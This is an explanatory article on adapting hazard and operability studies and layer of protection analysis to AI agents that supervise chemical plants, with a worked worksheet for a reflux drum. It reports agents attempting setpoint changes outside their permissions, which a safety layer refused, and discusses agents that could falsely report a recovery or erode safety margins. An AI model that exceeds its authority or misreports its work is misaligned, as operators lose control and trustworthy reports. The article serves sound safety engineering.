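# Applying hazard and operability analysis to AI agents in process industries

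## What are HAZOP and layer of protection analysis, and where does an AI agent fit in a plant?

Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) and layer of protection analysis (LOPA) are two standard methods for studying how a chemical or energy plant could have a serious accident. In a HAZOP, a team of engineers and operators goes through the plant section by section and looks for ways it could depart from its intended design. In a LOPA, an analyst takes one of the accident sequences the team found and estimates whether there are enough independent safeguards against it. Both methods were developed for pumps, valves, instruments and people. Researchers have now begun to connect simulated plants to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that read plant data, choose actions and carry them out through an interface. Automation companies sell products that they describe in similar terms.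 How well HAZOP and LOPA can find and bound an agent's failures depends a good deal on where the agent is placed in the plant and what it is allowed to change there.

### The layers of control

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) describes a simulated plant small enough to serve as an example. Isopropanol flows at 100 kmol an hour into a heated, stirred tank, where about 70% of it turns into acetone and hydrogen. The hydrogen leaves through a valve, and the liquid goes on to a distillation column that separates out the acetone. Real plants run this reaction in the gas phase and at much higher temperatures, so the numbers don't describe a real plant, but the layers of control around the reactor are typical.

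The sensors for pressure, temperature, level and flow are at the bottom, together with the valves, pumps and heaters that change these quantities. The next level up is the basic process control system, the automatic controllers that run the plant in normal operation. Each controller compares a measurement with a target value, called a setpoint, and moves a valve to reduce the difference. The isopropanol plant has eight of these control loops. Bigger plants often add software that coordinates many loops.

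The next layer is alarms and operators. Operators have to start the spare when a pump fails, and may have to cut the feed when a heat exchanger fouls. The basic process control system does not choose between such responses, and Vyas and Mercangöz point out that the safety system does not necessarily do so either. Operators therefore read the alarms (the example plant has 22), work out the cause, weigh the options and try to act before the plant shuts itself down. Most designers of AI agents want to hand this job to the agent.

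If nobody acts in time, the safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves, shuts equipment down when a measurement passes a limit. Each of its automatic functions, such as closing the feed at high pressure, is called an interlock, and engineers say the plant trips when an interlock acts. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) uses the revised Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation based on a 1993 control benchmark. The simulated plant's interlocks shut everything down if reactor pressure reaches 3,000 kPa, reactor temperature reaches 175 °C, or the liquid level in any of three vessels leaves its permitted range. The alarm limits lie inside the trip limits, so the operator has some time to respond before a trip. A trip carries some danger of its own because the sudden change strains the equipment,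 and it also stops production.

Relief valves and bursting discs are the last devices protecting a vessel from overpressure. The pressure itself forces them open, so they need no signal or software.

### How a HAZOP works

Pasman and Rogers's *HAZOP* traces the method to the British chemical company ICI, where engineers including Trevor Kletz developed it in the early to mid-1960s. The International Electrotechnical Commission published a HAZOP standard, IEC 61882, in 2001 and revised it in 2016. HAZOP is now a central part of the hazard analyses that the US process safety rule and the European Seveso directives require from companies with dangerous plants.

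The team uses the plant's drawings to divide it into nodes, which are parts small enough to study in one go. For each node, it writes down the design intent, which is what the node should do, precisely enough that a departure can be recognised. It then combines guide words with parameters such as flow, pressure or temperature. The standard's basic guide words are no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse and other than, with early, late, before and after for timing and order. For example, combining "reverse" with "flow" gives reverse flow. Each combination that makes physical sense is a deviation, and for each deviation the team looks for causes, follows the consequences and lists the existing safeguards. If the safeguards seem inadequate, it recommends improvements.

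For the gas space of the isopropanol reactor, the design intent is to hold 3.0 bar while hydrogen leaves as fast as the reaction makes it. The model's equations show why the second half of that sentence matters. The amount of hydrogen in the reactor, n, changes at the rate

dn/dt = r − F

where r is the rate at which the reaction produces hydrogen and F is the flow through the vent. The pressure is proportional to n and to the temperature. With 70% of 100 kmol an hour reacting, the vent has to pass 70 kmol an hour. If a partial blockage cuts that to 60, hydrogen accumulates at 10 kmol an hour, and the pressure climbs until it forces more gas through the valve or another outlet opens. An illustrative worksheet row for "more pressure" might then look like this:

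| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Node | Reactor gas space and hydrogen vent |
| Design intent | Hold 3.0 bar while about 70 kmol of hydrogen an hour leaves |
| Guide word and parameter | More, pressure |
| Causes | Vent valve partly blocked; pressure sensor reads low, so the controller closes the valve; heater stuck at high output |
| Consequence | Pressure exceeds the strength of the vessel; hydrogen and flammable vapour escape; fire or explosion |
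| Safeguards | High-pressure alarm and operator response; high-pressure trip with emergency cooling; blowdown valve; relief valve |

A careful team would list each cause on its own line, because the safeguards do not protect equally against all of them. If the sensor reads low and the alarm uses the same sensor, the alarm does not sound while the controller makes the problem worse. The trip still works if it has its own sensor.

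HAZOP has known weaknesses. Pasman and Rogers note that sessions are so tiring that the recommended limit is half a day at a time, that nobody can guarantee a complete list of scenarios, and that operators usually have no insight into the results for their own plant and sometimes no access to them. They also report an old complaint that HAZOP represents human error and organisational failure poorly. This matters for AI agents because an agent that takes over an operator's decisions is doing work that HAZOP has always covered poorly.

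### Layer of protection analysis

LOPA begins with a single cause and a single consequence from the HAZOP, such as the low-reading sensor and the burst reactor. The analyst estimates how often the cause, called the initiating event, happens. The analyst then keeps only the safeguards that are independent protection layers, meaning they can stop the sequence by themselves and do not depend on the initiating event or on one another. In the reactor, the alarm does not count because it relies on the faulty sensor, but the relief valve does. Each remaining layer has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. Multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by these probabilities gives an expected frequency for the accident, which the company compares with the frequency it will tolerate. This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, so the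 result is too low if a common-cause failure is possible, where one cause disables several safeguards at once (a power cut, a shared sensor, the same mistake in two calibrations). Much of LOPA's appeal is its simplicity, and Pasman and Rogers class it as relatively simple compared with a full quantified risk assessment.

### What an agent may change

Suppose an agent works out that the hydrogen valve is partly blocked. Its control authority determines how it can respond. An agent that may only advise can put a message on the operator's screen. One with authority over setpoints can lower the production rate, and the basic controllers will carry out the change. One with authority over procedures can start a prepared sequence, such as a staged cut in production. An agent with direct command can move the valve itself.

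Alhazmi's agent has the two middle kinds of authority. It runs on a reasoning model, a language model that uses extra computation to work through intermediate steps before it answers. It may move nine setpoints within fixed bounds, switch on two sets of advanced control loops prebuilt by engineers, and start any of four prepared procedures: a 25% production cut, a 50% production cut, a pressure reduction, and a move to the lowest stable rate. It may also do nothing or order a controlled shutdown. It cannot write to the eleven valves or the agitator. The agent makes a decision when there is a new alarm or a two-hourly check, at most 12 times in 48 hours, and software called a validator checks every proposed action before it takes effect. The agents of Vyas and Mercangöz likewise sit above the basic process control system and cannot bypass the protective logic.

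Ruling out valve commands restricts an agent somewhat less than it seems to, because the agent can still move valves by changing setpoints. In Alhazmi's setup, an accepted action takes effect after three minutes, and the basic controllers recalculate every 36 seconds. A bad setpoint therefore affects the valves within minutes, and the controllers then hold the plant to it just as they would to a good one. The restriction does limit how far each move can go, and it keeps a fast, predictable layer between the language model and the equipment.

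Koelemij (2026), a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, argues in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* that the central problem is authority, meaning what an AI may influence in the physical world. Koelemij distinguishes this from capability, meaning how well the AI predicts or reasons. An AI that only understands a reactor is not necessarily dangerous, but it may become so once it can influence the reactor. Authority ranges from planning and recommendations, through coordination of units and startups, to changing setpoints and operating sequences. The more authority an AI has, the more directly its decisions lead to physical consequences. Process safety engineers already assume that any controller, human or automatic, will sometimes be wrong, so they do not rely on a controller as the last defence against its own errors. Koelemij applies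 the same rule to AI, which may advise, coordinate and optimise but must not change shutdown logic, alter trip settings or bypass safeguards.

This argument rests on engineering principle, without data, and it is too simple to say that authority creates risk and capability does not. Koelemij acknowledges that advice can influence what operators do, and that risk emerges when capability and authority combine. A plant also grants authority on paper, but what an agent can actually access depends on its interface and network connections, and a more capable agent may discover more of that access. The argument still fits HAZOP and LOPA well, because a study team can write down and check an agent's authority, such as which nine setpoints it may move, but would struggle to establish how well the agent reasons.

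### What plants are using now

The best-documented case of AI directly controlling valves does not involve a language model. At the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials in Japan, operators used to adjust two valves on a butadiene distillation column about every 15 minutes, because conventional control could not keep the liquid level steady while making the most of waste heat. The automation company Yokogawa supplied a controller trained in a simulator by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored, operators then spent six months reviewing the controller's proposals and typing in the ones they accepted. After that, the controller moved the valves itself, at first for 35 days in early 2022.

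Yokogawa (2023) announced formal adoption after a field test of almost a year and reported a 40% saving in steam compared with manual control. Based on a search of public sources, it also called this the world's first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, now reports more than four years of operation without a problem caused by the model. These accounts come from the seller and a satisfied customer, with no independent evaluation to support them. Still, the four years covered real plant operation, including seasonal changes and maintenance shutdowns.

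The arrangement at Yokkaichi is close to what Koelemij recommends. The controller works inside rule-based limits, the alarms and interlocks remain active, and operators can switch it off and return to ordinary control. It directly controls only two valves on one column. Operators still needed time to get used to it. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that during the first 35 days operators phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

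In the process industries, "agent" can mean a reinforcement-learning controller as well as a language model. Yokogawa (2025) announced "multiple autonomous control AI agents" that control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They use the same reinforcement-learning algorithm as the Yokkaichi controller, and none of them reads procedures or explains its decisions. Yokogawa reported initial savings of 10% to 15% in amine and steam, though a detailed evaluation was still under way. The software company Imubit also promotes reinforcement-learning controllers for refineries in PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026), and says they can optimise every few minutes. Such a controller has fixed inputs and outputs, so it is much easier to describe in a HAZOP than a model that takes in text and can answer with any text.

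It is hard to tell which kind of AI Honeywell's system for the petrochemical company Borouge uses. The companies announced the trial in *Honeywell and Borouge Launch AI-Powered Autonomous Petrochemical Operations in UAE* (2025), promising the industry's first AI-driven control room designed for full-scale, real-time operation. On 9 June 2026, Honeywell (2026) introduced the product, Experion Cognition, after a live proof of concept at Borouge's Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi. Honeywell says that it makes "recommendations and automated decisions" and that AI-powered agents manage abnormal conditions on the operator's behalf. In pilots, it made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarm incidents. Borouge planned further demonstrations before any wider use. Honeywell does not specify the type of model, which setpoints or valves it may change, or how many decisions it carried out without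 a person. A hazard study would first need to know what the system has authority to control.

Clear examples of advisory systems are easier to find. At TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, a Honeywell pilot warns operators of dips in steam pressure 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before. Operators had acted on at least two of the alerts when Thomas Klein, the plant's process control engineer, described the pilot in Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026). A tool that predicted drum levels reached 75% accuracy, but switching drums also depends on conditions outside the model, and the refinery did not keep the tool. In November 2026 Evonik described COMPAS, a system at its Oxeno plants in Marl and Antwerp that recommends efficient operating points on a dashboard and leaves the decision to the operator. Engineers simulated more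 than a million operating scenarios and trained fast models on the results. Evonik reports about 6% less steam per unit of product and 8.8% less carbon dioxide in the first applications.

Language models are starting to enter this software. *Emerson adds AI agents to engineering, production software* (Cassels, 2026) reported on 1 December that the automation company Emerson was adding agentic features from the AI platform of its subsidiary AspenTech. In People's Daily Online's *China's chemical engineering large language model upgraded with task execution ability* (2026), the Dalian Institute of Chemical Physics presented the new version of its model as a step from knowledge to carrying out chemical tasks. Both are product announcements. In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, AspenTech representative Claussen said that a language model on its own would make something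 up if asked to explain a controller. AspenTech's system instead draws its answers from process simulations.

Most of the evidence on language models that act on a process comes from simulators and small rigs. Alhazmi's review of earlier work includes a laboratory temperature loop and a mixing module with a clogged pipe. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) comes closer to practice, with live runs in which an agent changed setpoints on equipment that controls the temperature and humidity of an experimental chamber. All its commands went through a safety layer, which refused 25 of the 61 commands in 14 runs. Fifteen of the refused commands named a setpoint that the agent had no permission to change in that run. Eleven of those 15 concerned the chilled water, which, according to the plant knowledge supplied to the agent, should be adjusted together with the supply air. A hazard team comparing the agent's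 knowledge with its permissions might well have noticed that they conflicted. The organisers of the workshop *LLMs and Agents for Process Industries*, at the IFAC World Congress in Busan in August 2026, called results in the field "intriguing but preliminary" and the gap to plant deployment substantial.

The best available figures on how widely industry uses AI for control are poor. They come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) collected 247 uses of AI in 14 sectors, partly from HSE staff and partly through an anonymous survey in late 2024. The researchers classed 21.0% as control of plant or equipment. Construction, transport and manufacturing dominate that category, which includes driverless quarry vehicles, warehouse robots and farm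 machines, so the share that concerns chemical processes must be much smaller. The respondents were self-selected, and Chambers and colleagues warn that the sample is not representative. Some respondents also used generative AI to help write HAZOPs, which is different from applying HAZOP to an AI.

The HSE survey has only one line on AI models that set fill-level limits dynamically and monitor for overpressure. The example deserves more attention because, if other safeguards rely on those limits, the AI has moved from control into protection, where Koelemij says it should never be.

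### Six assumptions

HAZOP and LOPA work on the isopropanol reactor because six assumptions about it are at least roughly true, but adding an AI agent makes each of them somewhat doubtful.

1. The design intent can be stated. For the reactor it is a pressure and a flow. Alhazmi's agent has instructions that rank process safety above equipment, then availability, quality and economics. That is an intent too, but a team would find it harder to say exactly when the agent has departed from it.

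2. Deviations can be listed one at a time. A worksheet has one row for more pressure and another for less flow. Koelemij describes the awkward case, a run of small changes to setpoints and alarm priorities that are each plausible and together use up the plant's margin.

3. Failure rates can be estimated. Companies have decades of records on valves and sensors of the same type. The four years at Yokkaichi are the record of one learned controller on one column, and they give no failure rate for a language model.

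4. The protection layers are independent. An agent reads many of the plant's instruments and may also influence alarms, setpoints and what the operator believes is going on, so a single error can reach several safeguards.

5. Operators can intervene. At Yokkaichi they can switch the controller off and go back to running the column as they did before. Honeywell, by contrast, offers its system as a way to widen each operator's responsibilities and to let less experienced people run the plant, and those are the people who would have to notice that the agent was wrong.

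6. The system stays as the team studied it. Companies tend to repeat a HAZOP every five years, and a model can change much faster than that. Yokogawa's own accounts of Yokkaichi are not easy to reconcile on this point: the 2023 announcement says that the same control model stayed in use after modifications to the plant, while the later customer story has a new version starting up in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. The two may refer to different shutdowns. A hazard team would need to know which version it was studying.

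## How is a HAZOP carried out on an AI agent?

A HAZOP team normally works from a drawing of pipes and vessels. To study an AI agent, it needs a drawing of the route from plant data to command, with the stages along that route as nodes. BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), the British edition of the first international HAZOP standard, already allows the part under study to be a step in a sequence as well as a piece of hardware. It also treats information as the likely subject in a computer-based system, in place of the material in a chemical plant.

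The rest of the procedure stays the same. The team usually has four to seven members. At least one of them should know how language models fail, because the guide words only prompt discussion and the team has to identify the causes itself.

### Dividing a decision into nodes

The agent Vyas and Mercangöz built for the isopropanol plant divides naturally into stages. The last row of the table comes from Alhazmi's design, which has a clearer check on whether an action worked.

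| Stage | What the agent does | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Reads 34 process measurements and 8 controller outputs; starts a decision after three abnormal samples in a row | Freshness, completeness, timing |
| Summarise | Collects alarms, pump states, trends and stored facts about the equipment | Completeness |
| Diagnose | Ranks possible faults from a fixed catalogue | Diagnosis |
| Plan | Chooses up to three commands | Direction, size, scope |
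| Act | Sends the commands that the validator accepts | Timing, scope |
| Check the result | Compares the plant's response with the predicted one after one and two hours | Freshness, completeness |

The parameters replace flow, pressure and temperature. Freshness is the age of the data, completeness is whether anything relevant is missing, and scope is which equipment the decision affects and how many commands it uses. "Less freshness" means a stale reading, and "reverse direction" means a setpoint that goes up when it should go down. The table's 12 pairs of stage and parameter and the standard's 11 guide words give 132 combinations. Many make no sense, such as "reverse freshness", and a team can drop those quickly.

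The team has to decide where the "act" stage ends. Vyas and Mercangöz distinguish four versions of every command: what the basic controller requests, what remains after the agent's intervention, what remains after the interlocks, and what the equipment does. If the stage ends when the software accepts the command, the team will miss failures such as a jammed valve that doesn't open further when the agent correctly orders more flow.

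The drawing also has to include the less obvious parts of the software, such as the fault catalogue, because a HAZOP covers only what the drawing shows. The simulator of Vyas and Mercangöz can produce 18 kinds of fault, while the agent's store of plant knowledge represents 16 fault modes. When a language model does the diagnosing, it is allowed to name only faults in the catalogue. Alhazmi likewise gives the agent a closed list of 12 diagnoses. A closed list prevents invented faults, but a fault outside the list gets the wrong name or none. If the catalogue is on the drawing, somebody is likely to ask what the agent does with such a fault.

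### What is the agent supposed to do?

Engineers can state the design intent of a valve that drains a vessel in one line: pass liquid at the rate set by the level controller. Conventional automation takes longer to describe, but they can still describe all of it. In its guidance on HAZOPs of batch processes, the UK Ministry of Defence tells teams to obtain the whole sequence of operations beforehand, including the state of the process at each step.

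A language-model agent has no such sequence. It composes a plan when something goes wrong, and it may compose a different, equally sound plan the next time the same fault occurs. The team can't call either plan a deviation without some other statement of intent to compare them with.

Robotics researchers have run into the same problem. *ARGOS* (2026), which proposes a method for deriving safety requirements for robots, objects that existing hazard analyses need a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift". It says this approach "fundamentally fails" when a robot's behaviour comes from open-ended instructions. Similarly, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) says that agents in general combine the unpredictability of language models with decisions whose effects build on one another.

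The objection is weaker for a plant agent with a narrow interface. The agent in Vyas and Mercangöz has five main kinds of command, including doing nothing, so a team can list everything the agent may order. But the team cannot list every combination and sequence of commands, or every reason the agent might choose them.

For the other half, the analyst can state conditions instead of a plan. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) does this for a robot that helps patients stand up. It lists what must be true before the robot acts, afterwards and throughout, then applies guide words to each condition. One condition is that the robot is in front of the patient. Applying "no" to it suggests a case where the robot is in the wrong place and the patient falls while trying to stand. Standing up has nine conditions, so six guide words give 54 possible deviations.

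The same approach works for an agent that manages a reflux drum, the vessel that collects condensed liquid at the top of a distillation column. The analyst first lists the permitted actions. In the isopropanol plant, the agent may change the setpoint for the drum's contents to anywhere between 16 and 40 kmol, cut the plant's throughput and start a spare pump. Each action has its own conditions. For example, the agent may start a spare only if the duty pump, the one normally running, has stopped, and may change the setpoint only while the controller is in automatic and a second measurement confirms the level.

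The next step is to define the forbidden plant states. The interlocks stop the plant if the drum holds 10.59 kmol or less, or 45.37 kmol or more, so the forbidden states have to include amounts somewhat above the lower limit and somewhat below the upper one.

An agent that never does anything will satisfy most rules about permitted actions and forbidden states, so the analyst also needs to write down some duties. For example, within three minutes of a pump failure, the agent must either start the spare or call the operator. Without such duties, the guide word "no" cannot be applied. The agent also needs a rule to leave alone disturbances that correct themselves. Alhazmi put that rule in the agent's instructions, but nothing enforces it there.

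A team can use conditions of this kind to recognise when the agent has done something unacceptable, but not to judge whether it chose well. Two plans may satisfy every condition even though one of them loses a day's production, so this way of stating intent serves the hazard part of a HAZOP better than the operability part. It also takes more work than usual, because these agents are meant for abnormal conditions, and BSI observes that most written design intents cover normal operation and rarely mention abnormal conditions.

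### Earlier adaptations, 1991 to 2022

Engineers began adapting HAZOP to computers long before they considered applying it to language models. The adapted method is usually called CHAZOP, which the safety consultancy exida expands as "control hazard and operability study" and describes as a study of the safety and reliability of control and computer systems. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) dates the first application to computer-based systems to 1992, although it also cites 1991 HSE guidance on computer-controlled plants. *A Guideline for HAZOP Studies on Systems* (Chudleigh, Catmur and colleagues, 1995) addresses systems that include programmable electronics.

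Several versions of CHAZOP soon appeared. The book *Computer Control and Human Error* reviews them and adds one based on past incidents. The causes it lists include treating the computer as a "black box", misjudging how operators will respond to it, and failing to tell operators about changes in data or programs. All three would be relevant to a study of an AI agent.

In *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, Pumfrey (1999) developed SHARD, a version of HAZOP for software, and revised its guide words during several case studies. Pumfrey's principles for such methods include keeping them as simple as possible and using concepts engineers already know.

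CHAZOP and SHARD dealt with programs whose logic engineers had written and could read. The behaviour of a machine-learning system comes from training data, and nobody specifies it line by line. Molloy and McDermid (2022) addressed this problem for the cameras of self-driving cars in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*. They thought SHARD assumed much simpler data than a camera image, so they gave the original HAZOP guide words new meanings. "No" meant that the system misses an object, "as well as" meant that it detects an object that isn't there, and "other than" meant that it classifies an object wrongly, as when a Tesla mistook the moon for an amber traffic light. They left out "before" and "after" and added "intermittent".

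The new guide word, "intermittent", came from a fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber test car repeatedly changed its classification of a woman crossing the road, and each time the software discarded the record of her movement. It identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before the impact. The word also suits an agent whose diagnosis changes from one decision to the next, which Alhazmi saw in simulation.

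Molloy and McDermid apply their guide words at the point where the perception component passes its representation of the world to the decision-making component, which has no other source to check it against. A plant agent's summary is in much the same position, which is a good reason to make it a separate node.

Qi and colleagues analysed the system in more detail, using an underwater vehicle as their example. They carried out one HAZOP on the whole system, one on the process of training and deploying the model, and one on the layers inside the model. They added the guide words "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable". At the training level, for instance, a wrong image label leads to poor accuracy. At the layer level, the worksheet covers learning rates and the settings of individual layers.

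A plant that rents a language model from a supplier cannot see the model's training data or layers, so its HAZOP team can use only the top level of this method. Both 2022 methods also concentrate on perception, and neither covers a system that writes its own plan. They are mainly of historical interest, though the guide word "intermittent" is worth keeping.

### Do agents need new guide words?

The most direct recent proposal comes from HSE's Science Division. In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, Chambers (2025) argues that traditional methods miss risks particular to AI, and adapts four of these methods, including HAZOP and LOPA. HSE funded the work, but the conclusions are Chambers's own and not HSE policy.

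The case study is a small driverless vehicle that carries parts around a factory, so it does not test the method on a chemical process. The adapted HAZOP worksheet, which Chambers labels conceptual, has five rows with a new guide word in each:

- Misinterpretation: the vehicle takes a reflective floor for open space.
- Bias amplification: it detects some objects, such as dark ones, less reliably.
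- Overconfidence: it is too sure of its clearance and tries a risky manoeuvre.
- Drift: its performance gets worse over time.
- Generalisation failure: it responds badly to an arrangement of obstacles that it has not met before.

A learned system can fail in all of these ways, but it is less clear whether the terms are guide words. BSI expects a guide word to name a type of deviation, and leaves the team to find its causes. "Bias amplification" and "generalisation failure" already include a cause. In those rows, the vehicle misses an obstacle or fails to respond to one, which "no" and "part of" cover. "Misinterpretation" does name a deviation, but it is the same one as "other than" applied to the vehicle's reading of its surroundings.

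The categories are easy to confuse, even in the worksheet. The row for "drift" lists concept drift, a change in the conditions that the model learned from, as one of the causes. "Contextual misinterpretation" appears again in the same presentation as a failure mode in failure modes and effects analysis, a different method that starts from a component's failure and works forward to the effects.

A guide word that names a cause narrows the team's search for other causes. A team that starts from "bias" will look at the training data, but one that starts from "the vehicle did not detect a dark object" may also consider a dirty lens or a broken lamp.

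There are still two good arguments for the new words. First, "other than" is so broad that an engineer who has never worked with machine learning may not know what to ask about, whereas "overconfidence" suggests something specific. Second, BSI requires teams to use suitable guide words to cover ageing, corrosion and other slow deterioration, even though design intents rarely include them. "Drift" serves a similar purpose for a model whose surroundings change.

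Whether "overconfidence" counts as a deviation depends on the design. If the agent reports its confidence but nothing uses the number, overconfidence is at most a cause of bad plans. In one set of checks that Vyas and Mercangöz tested, however, the validator applies a confidence requirement to each proposed command. Reported confidence that is too high could then help a poor command pass the validator, so "more confidence" is a deviation with a direct consequence.

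The case study cannot settle the matter, because Chambers did not compare the new words with the classic ones on the same vehicle. Its finding that most AI-related hazards came from data and algorithms is also less informative than it sounds, since the assessment left out hardware faults. A small trial by Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, gives some reason to think that the exact words are not very important. Five people examined an assistive robot with plain guide words such as "more" and "opposite", and came up with ethical hazards missing from the usual lists, such as a user's loss of confidence. All of them found the discussion after the guide words the most useful part. The trial had no comparison group and did not concern physical accidents. (Menon and Rainer also use the name CHAZOP, for a "Creative HAZOP" of short fiction that has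 nothing to do with control systems.)

A sensible approach is to keep the classic words, add "intermittent", and give the team Chambers's terms as a checklist of causes. The standard permits additional guide words as long as the team chooses them before the examination begins, so a company can add "drift" to the main list. Guiochet points out that no systematic method exists for adapting guide words to a new field, so the result depends on the expertise of whoever does it.

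### A worksheet for the reflux drum

In the plant of Vyas and Mercangöz, one pump returns part of the drum's liquid to the column as reflux, and another removes the rest as distillate, the acetone product. Each has a standby. The amount of liquid in the drum, M, changes at the rate

dM/dt = C − R − D − L

where C is the condensed liquid coming in, R the reflux, D the distillate and L any leak. In normal operation R is 80.0 kmol an hour and D is 73.2, so C must be 153.2 to keep the level steady. The level controller works by changing D.

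The agent in this example may move the level setpoint, cut throughput and start a spare pump. The original interface also lets it acknowledge alarms, operate equipment such as the emergency cooling and request the reset of some interlocks. Each of these actions would need its own rows in the worksheet. Vyas and Mercangöz chose the trip limits for their benchmark rather than deriving them from a HAZOP, so the worksheet is an illustration, not a design for a real drum.

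| Stage and deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe, less freshness: the level reading is ten minutes old | Data link freezes and repeats the last value | Agent leaves a filling or emptying drum alone | Level trips, which do not use this reading | Time-stamp readings; block level commands if the reading is over a minute old |
| Observe, no timing: a pump stops but no decision starts | A pump alarm alone does not start a decision | Drum fills while the agent waits | Operator response to the alarm; high-level trip | Let a pump alarm start a decision |
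| Summarise, part of completeness: the summary omits the pump states | Length limit during a flood of alarms | Agent moves the setpoint, which cannot restart a pump | Pump alarm; high-level trip | Reserve space for pump states and level margins |
| Diagnose, other than diagnosis: the agent mistakes a leak for poor level control | A falling level fits both explanations | Plant keeps running while flammable liquid escapes | Low-level alarm and trip; gas detectors, if the plant has them | Treat an unexplained fall as a leak; call the operator and shut down |
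| Plan, reverse direction: the agent raises the setpoint of an overfull drum | Agent confuses the level with the withdrawal rate | Controller holds back distillate and the drum fills further | High-level alarm and trip | Refuse setpoint moves towards the nearer trip |
| Plan, more size: the agent sets the level to 40 kmol | Agent builds up stock before expected trouble | Very little time remains if the distillate pump fails | High-level trip | Narrow the permitted range; limit each step |
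| Plan, as well as scope: the agent cuts throughput while starting a spare pump | A plan may contain three commands | Lost production; level may fall once the pump works; nobody can tell which command helped | Level controller; low-level trip | Allow one command at a time unless a written procedure combines them |
| Act, other than scope: the agent starts the spare distillate pump after the reflux pump fails | Similar labels, P-202B and P-201B | Column gets no reflux, its top warms and the product goes off specification | Pump and product-quality alarms | Accept a start only if the duty pump of the same pair has stopped |
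| Act, late timing: the command arrives minutes after the agent needed it | Slow model; validator refuses several proposals first | Drum trips first, or the command no longer suits the plant | Level trips | Give each command an expiry time; recheck the level before sending it |
| Check, part of completeness: the agent confirms that the pump runs but not that liquid flows | Check uses only the pump's running signal; an inlet valve is closed | Agent reports a recovery while the drum fills | High-level alarm and trip | Confirm flow and level trend within five minutes, or call the operator |

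The row for "more size" shows why a permitted range is a weak safeguard. Every setpoint from 16 to 40 kmol passes the range check, but Vyas and Mercangöz warn that the range does not guarantee a safe result. If the distillate pump fails after the drum has settled at its setpoint, and the other flows do not change, liquid accumulates at 73.2 kmol an hour. The drum then reaches the high-level trip in 24 minutes from a setpoint of 16 kmol, 14 minutes from 28 kmol, and 4.4 minutes from 40 kmol.

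The agent needs at least a minute of that time to collect its three abnormal samples, which are half a minute apart. If a command then takes three minutes to take effect, as Alhazmi assumes for the Tennessee Eastman plant, almost no time is left.

A low setpoint is no better if the fault is a leak. The benchmark's leak is 100 kmol an hour. Starting from 16 kmol, the drum reaches the low-level trip in 3 to 12 minutes, depending on how quickly the controller cuts the distillate. A team that wanted ten minutes' warning of either fault, without relying on the controller, would have to narrow the permitted range to about 27 to 33 kmol. The team can calculate this range without knowing how the language model reasons.

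The leak also shows how much depends on the statement of intent. At the distillate's composition, 100 kmol is about 5.8 tonnes, so in an hour the drum would lose more flammable liquid than the plant makes acetone. Vyas and Mercangöz count a plant stop as a bad outcome, and their list of commands contains no shutdown, although Alhazmi's does. That is reasonable in a simulator for comparing validators, but in a real plant it would be wrong for an agent to keep production going through such a leak. Cutting throughput would eventually send less condensed liquid to the drum and empty it sooner, even though it looks like the cautious choice. The team would have to include shutdown in the statement of intent as a duty and provide a command for it.

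Some of these deviations would never appear in the benchmark. In the comparative runs, Vyas and Mercangöz stop the simulated plant's clock while the agent decides, so a slow model does no harm and "late" cannot result from the model taking too long to decide. They disclose this, and their software can also run without stopping the clock. A company using the published runs as evidence for its own worksheet would have to leave the "late timing" row open.

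Nine of the ten rows list a level trip among the safeguards, so it matters whether the agent can affect the drum's two level trips. In the simulated plant it cannot, because it has no way to change their limits, and it can request resets of some interlocks but not of those that stop the plant, which include both trips.

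## Would such a study have found the failures seen in simulated plants?

A worksheet like the one for the reflux drum is easy to fill with plausible failures, but it is harder to tell whether agents really fail in those ways. Two simulation studies from 2026, Alhazmi's on the Tennessee Eastman process and Vyas and Mercangöz's OperAItor study on the isopropanol plant, describe enough mistakes to allow a comparison. Neither study was designed to test HAZOP, so the failures can only be matched to guide words in hindsight.

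### The Tennessee Eastman study

The Tennessee Eastman process turns gases into liquid products. A condenser and a separator recover the liquid, a compressor sends unreacted gas back to the reactor, and a last vessel, the stripper, cleans the liquid. Because the gas is recycled, a disturbance in one vessel reaches the others, sometimes hours later.

The plant has basic controllers and two sets of advanced loops. One set corrects the reactant proportions, and the other cuts production when the reactor pressure nears its trip limit. Alhazmi started every agent run with both sets switched off, because real plants often run that way when their composition analysers are out of service. The agent could switch on either set.

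The study has 13 scenarios. In five of them, the basic controllers cope by themselves, and the right decision is to do nothing. In another five, the basic controllers alone let the reactor pressure rise until the plant trips, while the full set of loops prevents the trip. The other three are changes of product grade that the basic controllers cannot follow. Each scenario covers 48 simulated hours and ran three times with different measurement noise, giving 39 episodes per supervisor. Three models supervised the plant, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort, so there were four supervisors and 156 episodes in total.

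For comparison, Alhazmi ran the same episodes with the basic controllers alone, with all the advanced loops on, and with a script of nine fixed alarm-response rules. The script had the same information, permitted actions and validator as the models.

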